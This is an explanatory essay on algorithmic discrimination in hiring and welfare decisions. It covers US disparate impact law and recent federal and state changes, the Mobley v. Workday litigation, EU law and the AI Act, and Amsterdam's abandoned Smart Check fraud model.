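1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
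3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less unequal effects.

The Act lets the applicant challenge a whole decision process if nobody can separate its elements for analysis. This could help people rejected by a model that combines hundreds of inputs.

Suppose women challenge the hiring tool that selected 40% of men and 30% of women because more of the men had experience. With 300 applicants of each sex, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred. The women can point to the tool's use of experience as the cause, and in *Griggs* that kind of evidence was enough, even though the employer had not caused the gap in schooling. The employer replies that experienced applicants are twice as likely to do the job well, which is a strong defence.

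At the third step, the women might propose giving experience half as much weight, which would halve the gap. But if the tool still selected 210 people, about 101 of them would do the job well instead of 108, so the employer could say that this alternative doesn't serve its needs as well. A short test of job skills would be a better proposal if it predicted performance as accurately as experience does and women passed it as often as men.

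### Inherited gaps that the law excuses

Under disparate impact law, whether an employer may select applicants by experience depends on whether experience is useful for the job, regardless of whether discrimination by other employers caused the difference in experience. The law can therefore remove a requirement that serves no purpose, but it often permits one that reflects a gap caused by earlier discrimination if the employer has a good reason to rely on it.

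Congress gave seniority systems even stronger protection. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a genuine seniority system is lawful even if it perpetuates discrimination from before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. An impact claim against the rule under which the women in *DeGraffenreid* lost their jobs can therefore fail, even if a court considers race and sex together.

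Discrimination law mostly does not cover class. If a tool rejects applicants from poor neighbourhoods, a Black applicant may have a claim because the practice disproportionately excludes Black people, but a white applicant rejected for the same reason usually has none. Exceptions include a federal credit law that protects people whose income comes from public assistance.

Impact law also covers only some decisions. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a government policy with unequal racial effects violates the Constitution only if it has a discriminatory purpose. Since 2001, private individuals have been unable to sue over unequal effects under Title VI of the 1964 Act, which covers federally funded programmes. Residents who object to a crime forecast therefore have a much weaker federal claim than a rejected jobseeker, unless they can prove intent.

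### The federal government turns against impact claims

Under President Biden, federal agencies treated automated systems as a reason to enforce civil rights law. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), several agencies warned that skewed data, opaque models and poor design could all lead to unlawful discrimination.

President Trump reversed the policy on 23 April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes the order's aim of eliminating the use of disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute.

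It still had a large effect on enforcement. Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact* reports that on 30 September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) closed all its pending charges based on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed the rules against unintentional disparate effects from its Title VI regulations. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases. Workers can still sue, but they have to pay for the statistical evidence or find a lawyer who will, and many rejected applicants do not know that a tool scored them.

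The fullest statement of the administration's position is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), by the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that gives legal advice to the executive branch. The office argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. In its view, nearly every job qualification has unequal effects on some group, so an employer who may be liable for those effects has a reason to watch the racial results of its decisions and adjust them. The office concludes that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers to do so.

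The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

To avoid the constitutional problem, the Office of Legal Counsel reads Title VII as forbidding only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. This brings the law close to Garcia's view that racism requires ill will somewhere. Under the Office's reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose. Applicants must prove that the practice, rather than an outside factor, caused the disparity. They must also identify an alternative that is equally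 effective once cost is considered.

This would change the result for many automated tools. A model that predicts performance even modestly well would probably pass the second step. In the hiring example, an employer could reject the lower weight for experience because it would lose about seven suitable people. It might also argue that earlier employers, not its tool, caused the gap. If courts accepted that argument, impact claims would seldom cover inherited disadvantage.

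The office's concern about race-based decisions is reasonable. Once an employer knows a test's racial results, it can be hard to tell whether a change is meant to improve the test or to reach a particular racial balance. Tools can also disadvantage white or male applicants, as they did in the résumé experiments where newer language models favoured Black or female names, although nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits caused this. The office holds that disparate-impact law protects majority groups too, so those applicants could bring claims under it.

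Its account of *Griggs* is less convincing. The office presumes that high-school diplomas and aptitude tests are related to the job, although Duke Power could not justify these same requirements. It replies that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts make intent plausible, but the Supreme Court accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent, and the 1991 Act requires the employer to demonstrate that its practice is job-related. An employer can also respond to a disparity without favouring anyone by race, for example by replacing an irrelevant test with a better one for all applicants.

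National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* explains that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state claims. The opinion also does not cover age claims, which the office expressly set aside. It does change what federal agencies do. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* reports that the EEOC rescinded its rule on voluntary affirmative action on 30 June. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on employee selection, which contain the four-fifths rule. If they are withdrawn, New York City's audit law would still require employers to publish impact ratios.

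Employers' lawyers can now use the office's arguments in court. Those arguments may succeed, because the Supreme Court took a similar approach to the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), where it required a strong inference of intentional discrimination. But the Court has not applied that approach to Title VII.

### The states' reply

On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, published the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. According to NFHA (2026), a national fair-housing organisation, the guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and health care.

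The state attorneys general argue that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite a law passed by Congress. They say disparate impact law does not condemn every difference in results, because a business can justify a practice by its needs. An employer is liable only if the practice excludes people unnecessarily or a less harmful option is available. They also argue that examining effects can expose unconscious prejudice and disguised intentional discrimination.

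The argument for finding discrimination without proof of intent is particularly strong for automated tools, where a search for intent may find nothing. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes this argument in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She says the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer can answer that without knowing how a model works or what its developers intended, and all applicants benefit if the employer stops using a test that measures nothing useful.

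The guidance tells employers and residents that these states will go on enforcing existing law, and a footnote makes explicit that it creates no new rights or duties. New Jersey and Illinois have gone further. New Jersey's rules, which took effect in December 2025, cover automated tools and hold employers responsible for software bought from a vendor, according to DCI Consulting's *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*. Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* reports that Illinois added impact protections to its human rights law in July 2026, effective from January 2027. An employer that recruits nationally may therefore face an impact claim from a state agency over a tool that federal agencies would ignore.

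### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on automated hiring is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, filed in February 2023. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) reports that Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. They also allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

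A long series of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. An applicant with that chance at each job would almost never be rejected 100 times in a row, but an applicant with a 2% chance, perhaps because the jobs were very competitive, would have a 13% chance of 100 straight rejections.

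Workday's main defence is that its customers make the decisions. A spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that the tools assess only qualifications and that employers keep full control of hiring. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but let the impact claims proceed. In 2024 she accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated the screening of applicants to its software. If Workday could not be held liable, applicants might have to sue hundreds of employers separately over the same tool.

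In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join a collective age claim against Workday. Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* explains that she treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as a single policy, even though its effects might vary between employers. More than 15,000 people have joined. In March 2026 she also held that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants as well as employees bring impact claims, HR Dive reported. Employers can defend against these claims more easily than against impact claims under Title VII, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

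Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 dealt mostly with California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe four decisions:

- The claims under California's employment discrimination law could continue, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Workday could be directly liable for its own conduct, and it did not matter that some applicants lived elsewhere.
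- One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, could argue that the tools use proxies for illness, such as medical leave.
- Another, FaithLinh Rowe, could not add a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, because she had not asked for permission to do so.
- For the same reason, the plaintiffs could not argue that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own job applicants.

At this stage a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling was not a finding that the tools discriminate. In early July, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that Lin had refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately.

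The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to represent classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that the case concerns three features, which were built by two companies and are switched on and configured by each customer. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from both the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not.

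If Workday is right about those employers, the plaintiffs' experiences reveal little about the tools. But the comparison would not clear the tools either, because rejection rates could still differ by age even if most applicants were rejected with or without them. Measuring that difference requires data on applicants' ages, which Workday says is missing from the material disclosed in the case. The plaintiffs also cannot see Workday's own bias tests. Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled in May that attorney-client privilege protects the data, because Workday's lawyers had curated it. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

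### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse on a protected ground. It requires no proof of a hostile motive, so a model that marked down women for being women could be directly discriminatory even if nobody intended it to do so. Indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

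The Court of Justice of the European Union applied these ideas to a neighbourhood in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company put meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where customers could not easily read them, and at normal height elsewhere. It said that people in the district had tampered with meters. The court held that even if this was true, Bulgarian judges had to consider whether there were less restrictive solutions and whether the stigma for everyone living there was out of proportion to the company's aims. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, but she could bring the claim because the measure harmed her too. The same reasoning might help any resident of an area that a company's risk score penalises.

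A European judge can thus ask whether a practice does more harm than its benefits justify, even if no alternative works equally well. In the hiring example, a judge might decide that halving the gap justified losing seven suitable people out of 108, though the employer could reasonably disagree. European law also excuses some inherited gaps. In *Cadman* (2006), the court held that employers may normally pay longer-serving workers more without specific justification, unless a worker raises serious doubts about whether longer service improves performance in that job.

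In *Danfoss* (1989), the court held that if workers could not understand a pay system and women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. Applicants to a company that uses secret scoring could make a similar argument, but they would first need evidence of a difference between groups.

The main European directives don't cover class, but French law has protected people in a vulnerable economic situation since 2016. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice refused to find discrimination on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation when it had found none on either ground alone. Crenshaw had criticised American courts for much the same reasoning.

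### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone has proved discrimination. It classes many systems for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing as high-risk. Their developers must examine the training data for likely biases, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Under strict conditions, developers may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. Public bodies and some companies must assess the likely effects on people's rights before using such a system. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role in them.

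The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups or replace the law on indirect discrimination. A developer can examine its data and still sell a tool that selects fewer women. A court would then have to decide whether that effect was justified. The Act also bans predicting whether a particular person will offend based only on profiling or personality traits, but it does not ban predicting where crime will happen.

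Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay wanted technical standards to be ready first, so that companies would know how to comply. People can still use equality law and the GDPR. In a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result.

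## What correcting a model can and cannot change

People can learn from an explanation how a system judged them, but the system keeps running. Whoever is responsible for it can correct the model, change the institution that uses it, or withdraw the system. Most of the evidence is about correcting models, because a model is easier to alter and test than a welfare office or a labour market.

### The case for correction

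People who discriminate may lie about it or not know they are doing it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that software is easier to investigate. They distinguish the "screener", which scores each applicant, from the "trainer", which builds the screener from past data and a chosen target. An investigator can look up the data and target that the trainer used. Although nobody can work out everything a screener will do by reading its code, the investigator can also run it again with one detail of an application changed, whereas a recruiter asked to repeat a decision would remember the first one.

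This works only if companies keep the data and the model and let investigators see them, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require them to do so. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that examining a model almost certainly costs less than examining human decision-makers through affidavits, testimony and tests for bias.

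Correction can be quick once someone has found the fault, as when Obermeyer's team changed what the health-care algorithm was trained to predict. Sometimes the correction requires giving the model a protected attribute, such as race. Suppose teachers write weaker letters for Black pupils, so that a Black applicant whose letter scores 6 does as well at college as a white applicant whose letter scores 7. A model without access to race has to treat the two letters differently, but a model with access to it can learn to add the missing point to the Black applicant's letter.

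The people whom hiring software would replace also discriminate. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, employers contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with white names, a gap equal to 9% of the contact rate for Black names. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Employers contacted men and women equally often on average, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Replacing people with a biased model might therefore reduce discrimination at one company and increase it at another.

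Racial gaps were much smaller at companies where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers, which suggests that how a company organises recruitment matters. The supplier behind a company's hiring website made little difference. These are correlations, so they don't prove that centralising recruitment would reduce discrimination.

### Hiring tools compared with recruiters

A hiring model usually gives higher scores to the kinds of applicant who have succeeded before. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built an alternative that also raises an applicant's score when the estimate is uncertain. Suppose a company has interviewed 400 people from one college and 16 from another, and hired 20% from each. The margin of error is about 2 points for the first college and 10 for the second. Adding these margins gives 22% and 30%, so the alternative model ranks the applicant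 from the second college higher. If the new interviews go badly, the estimate for that college falls and its advantage disappears.

The researchers applied both kinds of model to past applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American company.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
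| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

With the same applicants, one design more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of those selected, and the other more than doubled it. Both raised the share of women. The models' hiring rates are estimates, because the company had never interviewed many of the applicants the models selected. Hiring also depended on the judgement of the company's interviewers. Data on later job performance covered only a small group, but showed no sign that the models selected worse workers.

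Two recent experiments with real applicants also favour AI, at least in part. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool assessed the same recorded interviews. The AI's shortlists contained over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more applicants from under-represented racial minorities. Its scores predicted applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' did.

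But requiring applicants to record their answers without an interviewer cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 for a live online interview. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded version. An audit of the shortlist would miss the women who had already dropped out, and adjusting the scores would not bring them back.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with either a recruiter or an AI voice agent. Recruiters made the final decision in both cases, and applicants the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer. Chicago Booth reports that these applicants were also half as likely to report gender discrimination in a survey, although people can report only discrimination they notice.

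A Danish study is less favourable to AI. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, where recruiters search a CV database and may first look at a list of recommended candidates. They divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.70 for the top recommendations, 0.81 when recruiters ignored the list and 0.85 when they used it and then searched for themselves. The recruiters could not see candidates' names, photographs or gender.

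Recruiters chose when to consult the list, so the jobs in the last two groups may differ. The main ratios also compare all men and women in the database, whatever their occupation, and might be low partly because more of the vacancies were in male-dominated trades. Still, the recruiters reduced the imbalance in the recommendations, whereas the doctors in the health-care case corrected very little.

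### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

About 35,000 people in Amsterdam receive welfare. When someone applies, a caseworker decides whether to send the file to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of the investigations find nothing wrong. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model the city began designing in 2019 to take over this decision. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits.

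The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The developers chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

Amsterdam first tested its welfare fraud algorithm on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts rechecked the flagged files without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by citizenship.

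| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. By this measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants and men. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

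Even if the model had achieved perfect equality on this measure, innocent non-Dutch applicants could have faced a higher risk of being wrongly flagged than innocent Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 40% of the others. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 26% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 34% of the non-Dutch ones.

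The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records include 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of whom merited investigation, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of whom did. If each of the 40 Western cases that merited investigation counts as 1.25 people and each of the other 60 as 0.83, the Western group splits evenly, 50 to 50. The non-Western group also splits evenly if each of the 60 that merited investigation counts as 0.83 and each of the other 40 as 1.25. The model then learns from data in which nationality has no overall connection with meriting investigation.

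In testing, the correction almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

### The claimants' objections and the pilot

The city had consulted its Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, since the autumn of 2021. The council persuaded the developers to use fewer variables and drop age, but it remained opposed to the experiment, writing in March 2022 that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. The council said that using an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

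Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, objected that equal treatment by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. This is the problem Crenshaw described, and the number of combinations of characteristics soon becomes too large for anyone to test.

In 2023, the city went ahead and ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, but was no better at finding applications that merited investigation. Its biases had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not looked for.

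More than half of the training cases merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's cut-off was probably too low. That would explain the excess of flags, and a higher cut-off could have fixed it. Nobody has explained the reversal, though chance might account for some of it. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 14% of applicants overall, a gap between the sexes this large would arise about one time in nine without any bias.

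Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the Smart Check pilot in November 2023, although the project's manager had wanted another year of testing. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff.

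Amsterdam then went back to using its caseworkers, although it had found in its own tests that they were biased. It also repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said stopping was "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always thought so.

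The city government abolished the council in January 2024, soon after the model ended, because an evaluation had found that the arrangement did not work properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. The city's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* (openresearch.amsterdam) praise the council's "valuable input" on the model but leave out its request to end the experiment.

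Smart Check is good evidence that a model can pass a bias test and still fail in use. It is weaker evidence that no fraud model could be fair, because the pilot was short and one of its faults looked fixable.

### A fair score in an unjust institution

Even if Smart Check had worked and had wrongly flagged the same share of every group, claimants would still have had to document every change in their lives for officials who distrusted them, and to live on benefits that had not kept up with prices. Van der Vliet and other advocates considered these the real problems.

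Most fairness measures assess how a system distributes benefits and burdens. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws on Young to argue that these measures therefore overlook the social structures behind the distribution.

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green calls the usual approach "formal" fairness, because it covers only the moment of decision. Developers who use it face the conflict between fairness measures that the COMPAS dispute exposed. His alternative, "substantive" fairness, also covers the inequality that made the groups differ and the harm that follows from the decision. Reformers can reduce either the inequality or the harm. If courts jailed fewer people before trial, for example, an error in a risk score would do less damage.

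In pretrial detention, correcting a model and reforming the institution can support each other. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an estimate that New York could in principle jail 42% fewer defendants before trial, with no increase in crime, if an algorithm identified the riskiest defendants. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine-tenths of those in jail, would benefit most. But according to the original study, the same model could instead have reduced crime by up to a quarter with no change in the number jailed. The choice between jailing fewer people and reducing crime belongs to judges and legislators, however accurate the model is.

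In *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, Balch (2024) attributes algorithmic injustice to ownership, since large technology companies control the money, hardware and talent behind algorithms. Balch expects technical reform to fail unless users gain power over how companies develop algorithms. This may explain much about hiring software or Uber, but it fits Smart Check less well. A city government with no shareholders built that model in-house and published its details, and claimants still had little power.

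### Reparation and its legal limits

A model that treats everyone alike from now on does not undo past losses. Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang propose in *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021) that developers design systems to undo such losses, and abandon systems that cannot be made to do so.

In the audit example, women lost 15 places because of discrimination in first jobs. A developer could restore those places by raising the chances of all 200 inexperienced women from 20% to 27.5%. But only 50 of them lacked experience because of discrimination, and nobody knows which 50. Most of the increase would therefore go to the other 150, and inexperienced men would get none. Tang and colleagues found a similar problem with racial quotas in admissions, which can burden majority applicants from poor regions.

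This correction would probably be illegal in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. Kleinberg's correction for biased letters raises similar legal doubts. European law is slightly more permissive. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court of Justice allowed a preference for women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented, as long as employers considered each man's circumstances. An automatic bonus would be hard to reconcile with that condition.

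Some reparative aims don't require preferential treatment. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from their exploring model, it still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. An employer could also give less weight to every applicant's experience. Such measures help people an institution has overlooked for any reason, including class, but they cannot compensate particular victims.

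### Refusing a system

Amnesty International and de Zwart think governments should not use AI at all for decisions about people's lives in areas such as social services. One reason is de Zwart's doubt that a city is entitled to predict what citizens will do from data on past behaviour. But caseworkers also judge new applicants by their experience of earlier ones, so the objection seems to rule out their suspicions as well as the software's predictions.

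Nobody can rule out in advance that a model will discriminate. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that one can really establish discrimination only after it has happened. The first people a model scores therefore bear the risk, and welfare claimants cannot apply elsewhere. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions.

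Withdrawing a model returns the decision to people, who may decide worse than the model did. If the company in Li's study rejected the exploring model, Black and Hispanic applicants would presumably keep getting 9.4% of the interviews, whereas rejecting the standard model would protect them. The case for withdrawal is strongest where a model has not outperformed the existing process, a mistake can do serious harm and the people affected have no alternative. Smart Check met all three conditions by the end of its pilot.

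An institution can also stop selecting people to investigate. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited the home of every welfare applicant, which treated them equally but intruded on them all. Weerts suggests concentrating on preventing fraud, and de Zwart asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

### Who can act on which barrier

Developers control only some of the barriers that a claimant or jobseeker meets.

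| Barrier | Who can act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| A target or input that disadvantages a group | The developer and its client | Retrain the model and compare it with current decisions |
| A recruitment step that puts people off | The employer | Offer a live interview |
| Needless investigations | The agency | Ask for a missing document first |
| Harsh penalties for mistakes | The national legislature | Let local officials excuse honest errors |
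| Missing data and models | Legislators and regulators | Require companies to keep them |
| Unequal schools and first jobs | Governments and other employers | Fund schools fairly and stop discrimination in entry-level hiring |

Even a city may have limited control over the welfare system it works within. Amsterdam could end Smart Check on its own authority, but it says the national welfare system creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish people. A developer has even less influence, but it can refuse a contract or require its client to test the existing process first.

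Institutional reform is slow, so there is good reason to correct a hiring or health-care model in the meantime. The delay does little to justify introducing a new fraud model, because an agency can simplify its forms, or send a letter before an investigator, without one.
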